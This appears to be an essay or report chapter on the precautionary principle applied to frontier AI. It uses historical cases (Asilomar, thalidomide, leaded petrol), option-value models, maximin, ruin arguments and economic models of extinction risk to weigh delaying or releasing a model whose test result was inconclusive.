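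Critics of precaution reply that many alarms turn out to be false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed this claim for the second volume, building on a 2007 article with Martin Krayer von Krauss. They collected 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms and judged only four to be genuine: saccharin, food irradiation, a feared return of the southern corn leaf blight, and the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the government vaccinated over 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. They sorted the other 84 into these categories:

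- The risk was real after all.
- The scientific question was still open.
- Nobody had actually regulated the supposed danger.
- The critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for example by looking only at cancer.
- The complaint was really that the precaution had created a different risk.

The review is a useful corrective to careless lists of false alarms. But Hansen and his colleagues concluded in 2007 that fear of false alarms is no reasonable argument against precaution, which doesn't follow. They upheld four of 88 accusations of false alarm, but the share of precautions that were mistaken could be very different. Their categories also exclude some errors that matter for choosing a default. If officials ban something because of an uncertain risk and the question stays open for 30 years, people may lose a great deal without the case ever counting as a false alarm. The last category contains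 the harm that worried Sunstein.

### Asilomar

Biologists once imposed a precaution on themselves and later relaxed it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer, though nobody had evidence that this could happen. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better, and they apparently complied.

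In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced a pause on some genetic engineering experiments with safeguards that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Most experiments could resume, but a few had to wait. The riskier ones that went ahead had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into binding conditions for its grants.

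Researchers then tested the fears and found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium could hardly survive in the human gut. In another experiment, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus proved far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The institutes loosened the rules from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval. The FDA approved human insulin made by such bacteria in 1982.

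The precaution hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England, where the experiment failed, partly because of contaminated material. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to think the alarm had been baseless. But the absence of any apparent danger doesn't show that the pause was a mistake. If there was a 5 percent chance of serious danger, a sensible precaution would look unnecessary 19 times out of 20. The pause did little harm because it lasted only seven months and affected few laboratories. The rules that followed could be loosened because somebody had funded experiments that might show they were too strict.

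### The cases nobody recorded

All this history suffers from a selection problem. The record of what happened depends on which default people chose:

| | The technology was safe | The technology was harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People permitted it** | Customers enjoy benefits that anyone can count | Victims appear, sometimes decades later |
| **People restricted it** | Benefits never arrive, and few people miss them | A disaster doesn't happen, and few people notice |

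Both entries in the bottom row are nearly blank, so advocates of either default can accuse the other side of ignoring invisible losses.

Collections of past cases can mislead when the cases are chosen by how they turned out. Suppose scientists raised 1,000 warnings and 30 were right. A report on those 30 would teach a great deal about how governments ignore warnings, but someone who read only that report might think that warnings are nearly always right. Success stories about the internet have the same defect. Mistaken restrictions are also hard to identify later, because people learn that a product is safe largely by using it.

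When countries regulate a technology differently, comparing them can reveal the harms a policy prevented or the benefits it delayed. A German company sold the sedative thalidomide from 1957, and it caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children around the world. At the FDA, Frances Kelsey kept American sales on hold by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review clock. Without the evidence of the children harmed in Germany, her decision would have looked like obstruction. Researchers could also measure America's delays with new drugs because British patients were already taking them. If a developer releases an AI model in every country on the same day, researchers have little opportunity to make such comparisons.

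### Choosing the comparison

Frontier AI resembles each of these technologies in some respects:

| Comparison | What frontier AI shares with it | Where the comparison fails | Default it seems to favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The internet | Cheap to copy, with countless uses nobody planned | Early websites couldn't carry out tasks by themselves | Permissionless innovation |
| New drugs | The maker can test before sale and knows most about the product | A drug has a few defined uses and a stable effect | Strong form |
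| Nuclear power | Large benefits along with a feared rare disaster | Reactors are few, fixed and easy to inspect | Either, depending on which losses one counts |
| Asbestos and leaded petrol | Wide adoption before anyone understands the harm | Their harm was slow and physical | Weak form at least |
| Recombinant DNA | Experts themselves raised the alarm about a hypothetical danger | Publicly funded scientists did most of the work | A short pause, then rules that loosen or tighten with the evidence |

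Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will usually compare AI to the internet, and someone who fears one will usually compare it to nuclear reactors. Each comparison implies rough values for the chance of harm and for the two losses, which are what the parties disagree about. Once they agree on a comparison, the default follows almost automatically. If the comparison is the internet, the developer with the inconclusive test would release the model. If it is drugs, the developer would hold the model until the test is clear, and if it is Asilomar, the developer would wait a few months while someone runs a better test.

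The cases are more useful for narrower questions. The FDA's fees are good evidence that hiring reviewers can shorten the delay from review before sale, and leaded petrol is good evidence against leaving safety research to the company that sells the product. These lessons would hold for AI even if it were otherwise unlike drugs or petrol. But studying earlier technologies cannot establish whether this model could have finished breaking into the network.

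## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A better test might show whether the developer's model could have finished breaking into the network. The developer could hold the model back until someone has run that test, though this would mean losing some early benefits. In the 1970s, economists studying forests worked out when such a wait is worthwhile.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects that permanently destroy part of the natural environment. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to loggers. If they preserve it this year, they can still allow logging next year, but if they allow logging this year, they can't get the forest back. When they expect to learn more about what the forest is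 worth, preserving it has an extra value, called option value, because it keeps the choice open while they learn.

The French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument, also in 1974. The OECD notes that the argument applies only where uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more occur together. It holds even for an official who doesn't dislike risk and counts every gain and loss at its expected value.

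### Two periods

Suppose the developer's model has a 10 percent chance of being harmful and would be on sale for two periods of six months. A safe model brings a benefit of 10 in each period. A harmful one causes a permanent loss of 100, whenever the developer releases it. (The numbers are invented, and later benefits count as much as early ones.)

Releasing the model now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so an analyst who compared this only with never releasing it would recommend release. But if a test during the first period will reveal whether the model is safe, the developer can wait and release it in the second period only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than releasing now, even though it gives up half the benefit of a safe model.

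More generally, let *p* be the chance of harm, *B* the benefit of a safe model in one period and *L* the permanent loss from a harmful one. Releasing now is worth 2(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*B*. The developer should therefore wait if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

The left side is the expected harm that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected benefit that it gives up. This is the earlier comparison of wrongful permission with wrongful restriction, except that *B* is now the loss from holding back a safe model for one period instead of forever. With these numbers, releasing the model has a positive expected value if the chance of harm is below about 17 percent, but waiting is better if the chance is above about 9 percent. Between those two figures, anyone who ignores the option of waiting would release the model when it would be better to wait.

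The answer changes if the developer can reverse the release, or if nobody learns anything during the wait:

| | Release now | Wait, and a test reveals the truth | Wait, and learn nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irreversible release, loss of 100 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Release reversible after one period, loss of 20 | 16 | 9 | 7 |

In the second row, the developer can withdraw a harmful model after one period, so the loss is limited to 20. Releasing now is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, far more than waiting. If the developer had only a 50% chance of withdrawing the model in time, and the loss were otherwise the full 100, releasing now would still be worth 12.

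If the harm is permanent but the developer learns nothing by waiting, releasing the model in the second period is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. A developer who waited would therefore never release it, so waiting is worth 0 and releasing now is better. In the first row, all the value of waiting comes from the test. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes the correction as a kind of tax on irreversible acts. The tax equals the value of the information, here 9, and it turns the apparent gain of 8 from immediate release into a loss of 1.

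A real test would miss some harmful models. If this one never raised a false alarm, it would have to catch more than 90 percent of harmful models to justify a six-month wait. A three-week wait would lose about 1.2 of the 20 in benefits, so a test that caught only 11 percent of harmful models would be good enough.

A shorter wait can also make the uncertainty about *p* matter less. Informed guesses about the developer's model ran from 2 to 20 percent, on both sides of the 9 percent threshold for a six-month wait. The threshold for a three-week wait is about 1 percent if the test is conclusive. All the guesses are above that, so people who disagree about the danger by a factor of 10 could still agree to wait three weeks.

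### Learning from tests or from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone cut down the forest. In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman pointed out that sometimes only development produces that information. Fisher and Hanemann agreed this strengthens the case for some development. They gave the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. But they thought knowledge about environmental harm usually comes from separate research. Biologists can, for example, study the medicinal properties of a rare plant without anyone clearing its habitat.

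They also asked how much development is needed to get the information, since a company can drill an exploratory well without developing the whole oil field. Suppose no laboratory test can show whether the developer's model is harmful, but a trial with 5 percent of its customers can. If benefits and harm are proportional to the number of customers, a trial in the first period is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 10) − 0.1 × 5 = 8.95. This is better than the 8 from releasing the model to everyone, and nearly as good as a perfect test.

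Small trials reveal common faults much better than rare misuse. Suppose a developer has a million customers and first releases a model to 50,000 of them. A fault that affects one customer in 1,000 will probably affect about 50 people in the trial, and somebody should notice. But if one of the million would use the model to attack a hospital, there is only a 5 percent chance that he is in the trial, and less if the developer vets the participants. If he is in it, he might do as much damage as he would after a full release, because one attacker's harm isn't proportional to the number of customers.

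So the better default depends on whether a release can be reversed and whether people learn about the harm from testing or from use. Permissionless innovation suits a product that the maker can withdraw and whose faults appear only in use, provided the conditions for learning by error are met. A default of waiting suits a product that could do permanent harm and whose dangers show up in tests. If the harm is permanent and only use can reveal it, a small trial is attractive when it is informative. When it isn't, option value gives no reason to wait, and the choice is whether to take the gamble. On these numbers the gamble has a positive expected value, though someone who puts extra weight on the worst outcome might still refuse it.

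### Two models of AI adoption

Two economic models of AI reach opposite conclusions about waiting, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should adopt a new technology. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have already adopted the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that there won't be one.

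The planner should therefore introduce the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least harm. In the paper's illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, in which case the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. The best course is to take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

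In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly if the harm it could do is large. One reason is that the harm grows with the technology's capabilities, as when an AI system that writes better also produces more persuasive disinformation. The other is that when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, most of their value lies far ahead, so a delay now loses relatively little of it. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

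In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. The developer has the same incentive. If it expected to pay for only half of a loss of 100, releasing its AI model now would be worth 13 to the company and waiting only 9, so it would release now. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector according to the harm it doesn't pay for, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They call the second policy a regulatory sandbox, though it is closer to a temporary ban than to supervised tests like those run by Britain's financial regulator.

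The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and the two economists say that the values behind them are hugely uncertain. Their assumption that the planner learns about the risk even when nobody uses the technology is more questionable. Their formula implies that no sector should adopt the slower-growing technology for about the first 18 years, during which the planner's estimate of the chance of disaster still falls from 20 to about 9 percent. They defend the assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for breaking into networks, which testers can try in a laboratory, but only if somebody does the testing. According to an article in Business & Finance, Acemoglu had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter called for developers to spend the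 pause writing safety protocols, so its signatories did not expect time alone to help.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes nearly the opposite. In his two-period model, people can discover harm in the first period only by using the technology. The chance of discovery is proportional to use, so if half the economy adopts a harmful technology, there is a 50 percent chance that people discover the harm. This makes it hard to learn much from a small trial.

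In this model, even a moderately pessimistic planner should adopt the technology quickly if people can reverse adoption. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 10 per period and has a 20 percent chance of also doing damage of 60 per period. The planner expects to lose 2 in the first period, but full adoption reveals whether the technology does damage. The planner continues only if it does not, which adds an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the second period, for an expected total of 6. If the planner could not reverse full adoption, the expected loss would be 2 in each period.

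| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How people learn about harm | Time passes without a disaster | They use the technology, and more use reveals more |
| Reversing adoption | Possible in some sectors, by chance | Either always possible or never possible |
| What learning does to early adoption | Slows it | Speeds it up if reversible; if irreversible, slows it for optimists and speeds it up for some pessimists |

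An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology based on the present evidence. Gans also tries Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning", in his own model. Like them, he finds that the prospect of learning can justify delay when adoption is irreversible. Lab learning does not affect early adoption if adoption is reversible, because the planner can change course later.

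Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work for drugs and many physical products, but he thinks they can miss harms that arise from how people respond to a technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work by Economic Policy, the journal that published it, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Laboratory tests can't easily show whether students who use AI for years will learn less. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits the developer's model better, because the feared harm is a break-in and the developer could probably learn much of what it needs to know from more testing.

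Acemoglu and Lensman say it may be impossible to remove AI models from secondary education once they are established, even if they turn out to harm learning. If they are right, and Gans is right that only use reveals the harm, neither a long ban nor rapid adoption everywhere looks sensible. Some schools could try the models while others waited long enough for their students to be compared. Such a trial would work better than Gans's formula suggests, because an effect on most students would be visible even in a small share of schools.

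### Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm

Option value gives the precautionary principle a more defensible basis than the claim that governments should avoid every plausible risk. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this loss as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. For the developer's three-week delay, the premium is about 1.2 if the model is safe. Sunstein sets no general level for the premium and says it depends on the details.

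Cass Sunstein pointed out in a 2008 essay that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working. Irreversibility therefore justifies giving something up to keep an option open only if the harm is also serious and preventing it is worth more than what is given up.

People may also call a loss irreversible because what they lost was unique. People who would mourn the tiger's extinction don't think any amount of money could make up for it. Sunstein treats this as a separate idea, which is a reason not to measure every loss on one scale but doesn't favor any particular policy. Similarly, compensation after an attack on a hospital can support the families of patients who died but can't replace the patients, which is a reason to want more than lawsuits when lives are at stake.

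Sunstein's principle also requires regulators to identify the status quo they are preserving. With climate change, waiting for more evidence before cutting emissions allows greenhouse gases to build up, and some of them stay in the atmosphere for centuries. He cites Richard Posner, an American judge, who argued that modest cuts now would create the option to stop or slow warming more cheaply later. Option value can therefore favour acting early. Delaying regulation of an AI model may close off options that delaying its release would keep open. Once hospitals rely on a model, though, switching it off would also be a drastic change, so preserving the status quo might mean leaving it on.

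### When restraint is irreversible

Irreversibility alone is no argument for restraint, because restraint can do permanent harm too. Sunstein rejects a simple reading of his own principle for this reason, saying that regulators often deal with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A country that closes coal plants may build nuclear reactors, which carry irreversible risks of their own. Companies also can't recover the money they spend on complying with a rule.

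Lives lost to delay are the most serious case. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. If the units in the developer's case are lives, a safe model saves 10 people in each period and a harmful one kills 100. Waiting then leads to 9 deaths on average and prevents 10. The deaths are permanent on both sides, so permanence doesn't favour either, and waiting is still better. If a safe model saved 12 people per period, waiting would be worse. It would still have an option value, because the developer can end the delay when the test is done but can't end the harm from a model it has already released. The lives lost to delay sometimes outweigh that value.

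Some delays become permanent. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. If a six-month pause has a chance *r* of turning into a permanent ban, waiting for the perfect test is worth (1 − *r*) × 9 instead of 9. Releasing now is worth 8, so the pause is a mistake if *r* is above about 11 percent. For a three-week delay, *r* would have to exceed 50 percent. The risk of a permanent ban is a strong objection to long pauses under laws that stay in force until officials repeal them. It is a weaker objection to a delay that expires automatically, like the 60-day review in the American drug law of 1938, although Kelsey's use of that law shows that officials can restart the review period. Governments also sometimes relax precautions, as they did with the rules on recombinant DNA. Releases can be just as hard to reverse, as with the hiring tool that employers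 came to depend on.

A country that holds back may also lose its lead. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They prefer that governments keep their options open by building the capacity to regulate. Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes no rival countries, and its planner controls the whole economy. A single country that followed their advice and used no AI for 18 years could fall too far behind to catch up.

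If a rival will certainly release an equally dangerous model during the wait, waiting prevents nothing. But waiting does harm only if the rival's model is more dangerous or the rival's lead is itself damaging. Both are possible, though a damaging lead is more plausible after a delay of several years than after one of three weeks. The argument about rivals also counts against some releases, because a developer that publishes its model's weights gives them to every rival.

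## Catastrophic harm and the weight of the worst case

In the earlier example, releasing the developer's model immediately was worth 8 on average. Someone could accept that arithmetic and still refuse the gamble because they think the possible loss is too terrible for an ordinary gain to offset.

This argument rests on the size of a harm, which is separate from its permanence. If an AI program deletes the only recordings of a village's dialect, the harm is irreversible but hardly catastrophic. The Great Depression was catastrophic but not permanent for the American economy as a whole, although many families never recovered. Output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, a loss no insurer could have covered, but by 1936 it had passed its old peak. Extinction would be both catastrophic and irreversible, and arguments about the worst case often shift from catastrophes in general to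 extinction.

### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an illustration by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who follows maximin picks B. If you knew the chance of the bullet was one in ten million, you might prefer A, so the example depends on your not knowing the odds.

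Gardiner recommended maximin only under certain conditions. He took three of them from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice, and added the last one below:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little for any gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

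Reliable probabilities are scarce for frontier AI. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for an answer. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation, because officials can usually put some bounds on the odds. Bounds are enough to choose between two policies when every informed guess favors the same one. The guesses about the developer's model range from 2 to 20 percent, however, and a permanent ban becomes better than immediate release at 17 percent. Because the guesses fall on both sides of that threshold, there is some room for maximin.

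Some economists reject this approach. Milton Friedman denied that people ever face unknown odds, since their choices reveal the probabilities they implicitly assign. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this wouldn't show that the dogs never face unknown odds. Other economists objected to Rawls that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection fails when the odds are unknown, but he concedes that it has force when officials know the odds are tiny, say between 0.02 and 0.05 percent.

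A simultaneous attack on most of a country's hospitals would clearly be unacceptable. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that the threat must also be realistic. This requirement is in slight tension with unknown odds, because calling a threat realistic means judging that its probability is too high to ignore. A threat can be realistic and still have unknown odds only if people know roughly its minimum probability and little more. The developer's testers are close to that position. The model completed most steps of the break-in, so success is a realistic possibility, but they can't say how likely it is.

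The main dispute is over the gains that precaution gives up. Rawls's chooser gives up almost nothing by playing safe, so Sunstein says the advice to play safe is close to trivial in that case. In real disputes, precaution means giving up much more. Gardiner thought climate change met Rawls's condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein answers that a society that followed maximin would cut emissions so fast that many people would lose their jobs or fall into poverty. He also thinks that removing every worst case from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. Someone with a currently incurable disease that AI might help to cure has good reason to care about those gains.

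But how much people give up depends on the restriction. Gardiner's condition can hold for a three-week delay and fail for a permanent ban, even though both address the same fear about the same model. The delay must also improve the worst outcome, and it will only do that if someone uses the three weeks to test or fix the model.

Sunstein's tone on maximin has shifted. In *Maximin* (2019) he called the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive in some circumstances. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) he gave more attention to those circumstances and argued that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous. In 2024 he proposed asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people would lose by avoiding it, a rough test that needs no probabilities. Suppose allowing a technology would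 bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require a ban, which seems absurd. If the worst case were a million deaths, a ban would be much more attractive.

He adds that a society facing 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown odds could spend everything it had on the first few and have nothing left for ordinary dangers that are 90 percent likely. This is a powerful objection to maximin as a general rule. The end of his article is therefore surprising, because he says there of taking too many precautions, "well, so be it". By his own test, that attitude is reasonable only when the precautions are cheap.

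*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two foundations that worst-case reasoning can have. One is that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is that bad outcomes should get extra weight even when the odds are known. Pessimism about unknown odds should fade as evidence arrives, so it suits a default rule. Extra weight on bad outcomes would remain, and could justify restricting a model even after everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was exactly 1 percent.

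### Ruin

A gambler who loses everything can't place another bet, however good the odds. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call such a loss ruin and argue that small risks of it add up. If each release of a new AI model has a chance *q* of causing ruin, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a 1 percent risk per release, the chance of surviving 100 releases is about 37 percent.

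| Risk per release | Survive 10 releases | Survive 100 | Survive 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

Taleb and colleagues point out that if one release looks like a reasonable one-off risk, the next will look just as reasonable. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". Under this strong form of the precautionary principle, whoever proposes an activity that carries such a risk would have to show with near certainty that it is safe.

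They confine this demand to harm that could spread through a whole system and end it. They exclude nuclear energy because its possible harm is comparatively limited and better understood, but include genetically modified crops. Farmers have grown these crops since the 1990s without anything resembling ruin, and Sunstein says the example now looks badly out of date. An attack on hospitals, however terrible, would not be ruin in this sense. For AI, the argument covers only something like extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover.

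The 37 percent figure also depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the risk of each release is independent of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that advanced AI models are uncontrollable, in which case the first release is fatal, and a 99 percent chance that all of them are safe. A single release, considered alone, would still carry a 1 percent risk, but the chance of surviving all 100 would be 99 percent.

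A less extreme case is probably closer to the truth. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that every release carries a 2 percent risk and a 50 percent chance that none carries any. The first release again has a 1 percent risk on average, but the chance of surviving 100 releases is now about 57 percent. After 100 safe releases, people could also lower their estimate of the chance that the technology is the dangerous kind from 50 to about 12 percent.

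Taleb and colleagues reject this sort of learning because evidence of ruin arrives too late to use. They are right that a short record proves little, since 10 safe releases would lower the 50 percent only to about 45. But they do accept survival as evidence if the record is long enough. They regard natural variation as practically safe because the Earth has survived trillions of such variations a day for three billion years.

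The other assumption is that the risk stays constant. If it starts at 1 percent and halves with each release, the total chance of ruin never rises above about 2 percent, however many releases follow. If it doubles instead, the chance of surviving six releases is below half. Better safeguards lower the risk and greater capabilities raise it, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which effect will be larger. Because these risks accumulate, a regulator who judges each release separately may approve a series that nobody would have approved as a whole.

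### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it destroys the whole future. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. The argument still has great force if the loss is finite. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, and those lives count equally, the expected loss rises to about a million lives.

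The objection to treating extinction as an infinite loss is that it would justify any restriction. Nobody can prove that a new spreadsheet program has exactly zero chance of leading to human extinction, and an infinite loss makes evidence about the size of that chance irrelevant, as in Kaivanto's account of the strong forms of the precautionary principle. The argument doesn't reliably favour restriction either, because banning the spreadsheet also has some tiny chance of leading to extinction, and the calculation can't rank two infinite losses.

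Very large finite stakes lead to a similar problem. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say that one prominent argument from the value of the far future "overshoots" because it implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. They conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on this argument. They also think governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

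One possible repair is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, as Gardiner's demand for realistic threats might suggest, but the cutoff would have to apply to the whole series of releases. If regulators instead ignored every risk below 1 percent for each release, they could approve 100 releases that each carried an independent 0.9 percent risk of catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 40 percent.

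A better fix is to value the lives at stake as governments ordinarily do. American agencies use about $10 million per life when they set safety rules. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk materialises over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, though less if the spending doesn't reduce the risk much. In most of the cases Jones tries, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that achieves little.

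With a risk of one in a billion, the same method gives one cent per person, or about $3.4 million for the United States, so it doesn't justify every restriction. But it requires an estimate of the risk, which the argument from infinite loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How much risk would growth justify?

Jones had earlier asked the opposite question, how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) he imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1 percent of 6, or 0.06 of a year's consumption, and a gain of 0.10, so people should go ahead. If the risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.12,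 and they should stop at once.

With the 1 percent risk, how long they should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, even infinite wealth would then bring well-being only to 7. People with more to lose and less to gain should stop sooner:

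| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

These results count against part of the argument from ruin. Taleb and colleagues assume that if one small risk is reasonable, the next one must be too. In Jones's model that assumption fails, because as people get richer they gain less from further growth and lose more if they die. They can sensibly take the risk for a few years and then stop, provided someone can make everyone stop. Jones doesn't discuss how.

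His second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption, and AI may also help people live longer. This table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
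| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

Halving the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5, would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. That would matter more than infinite wealth to anyone with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk from AI towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but can push it above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate, since all later generations would live longer too.

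Regulators should not use these tables to set a permitted level of risk. Jones says the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent are made up, and he finds the results for a risk aversion of 1 unappealing, a view he says is common in economics. Even with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the permitted risk ranges from about 2 to 29 percent, depending on whether AI would greatly lengthen lives. The median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that he cites in the 2025 paper were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Both fall within that range, so people could agree on those estimates and still disagree about whether to proceed.

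The models also leave out several things that favour caution. Research might make AI safer while people wait, and many people think extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over time. Jones expects poor people to accept larger risks than rich people would, because they would gain most from growth, but everyone would face the same extinction. Tom Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* considers pausing, and after correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that some pause is optimal in certain cases.

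### Catastrophes on both sides

Restraint could also lead to catastrophe. Winter and Bullock doubt that the risks of AI are "more infinite" than its benefits, since AI in the right hands might prevent a nuclear war or a global pandemic. They add that a richer society may be more willing and able to invest in preventing disasters. Jones cites other economists who suggest that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great dangers but not yet rich enough to spend enough on reducing them. If so, faster growth might be safer because it would shorten that period.

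The possibility that restraint, like release, could end in extinction is a serious problem for every argument in this section. Maximin favours neither option if both have the same worst case. Small risks also accumulate under restraint, so a world with a constant 0.1 percent annual risk of destroying itself in a nuclear war has only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Sunstein warns in *Maximin* that new technologies may also have a small or unknown chance of producing miracles, which he describes as a mirror image of the worst case.

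The possibility that AI could prevent a catastrophe doesn't by itself show that the risks of developing it and forgoing it balance, because that depends on the size of each risk. Suppose the world without advanced AI has a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic war or pandemic in the next 50 years, and AI would add a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe of its own. If AI cut the existing risk in half, the total would fall to about 4.5 percent. If it cut that risk by only a fifth, the total would rise to about 6 percent. AI would have to cut the existing risk by about two-fifths to break even, and nobody knows whether it would.

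The comparison also depends on how long the restriction lasts. If the 5 percent risk is spread evenly over the 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe in any three weeks is about 1 in 17,000, which is the most protection a three-week delay could give up. A test that caught one dangerous model in ten would be worth that delay if there was more than about a 0.06 percent chance that the model being tested could cause an equally bad catastrophe. A ten-year ban gives up far more protection, and it may only postpone the danger from AI unless researchers use that time to make the technology safer.

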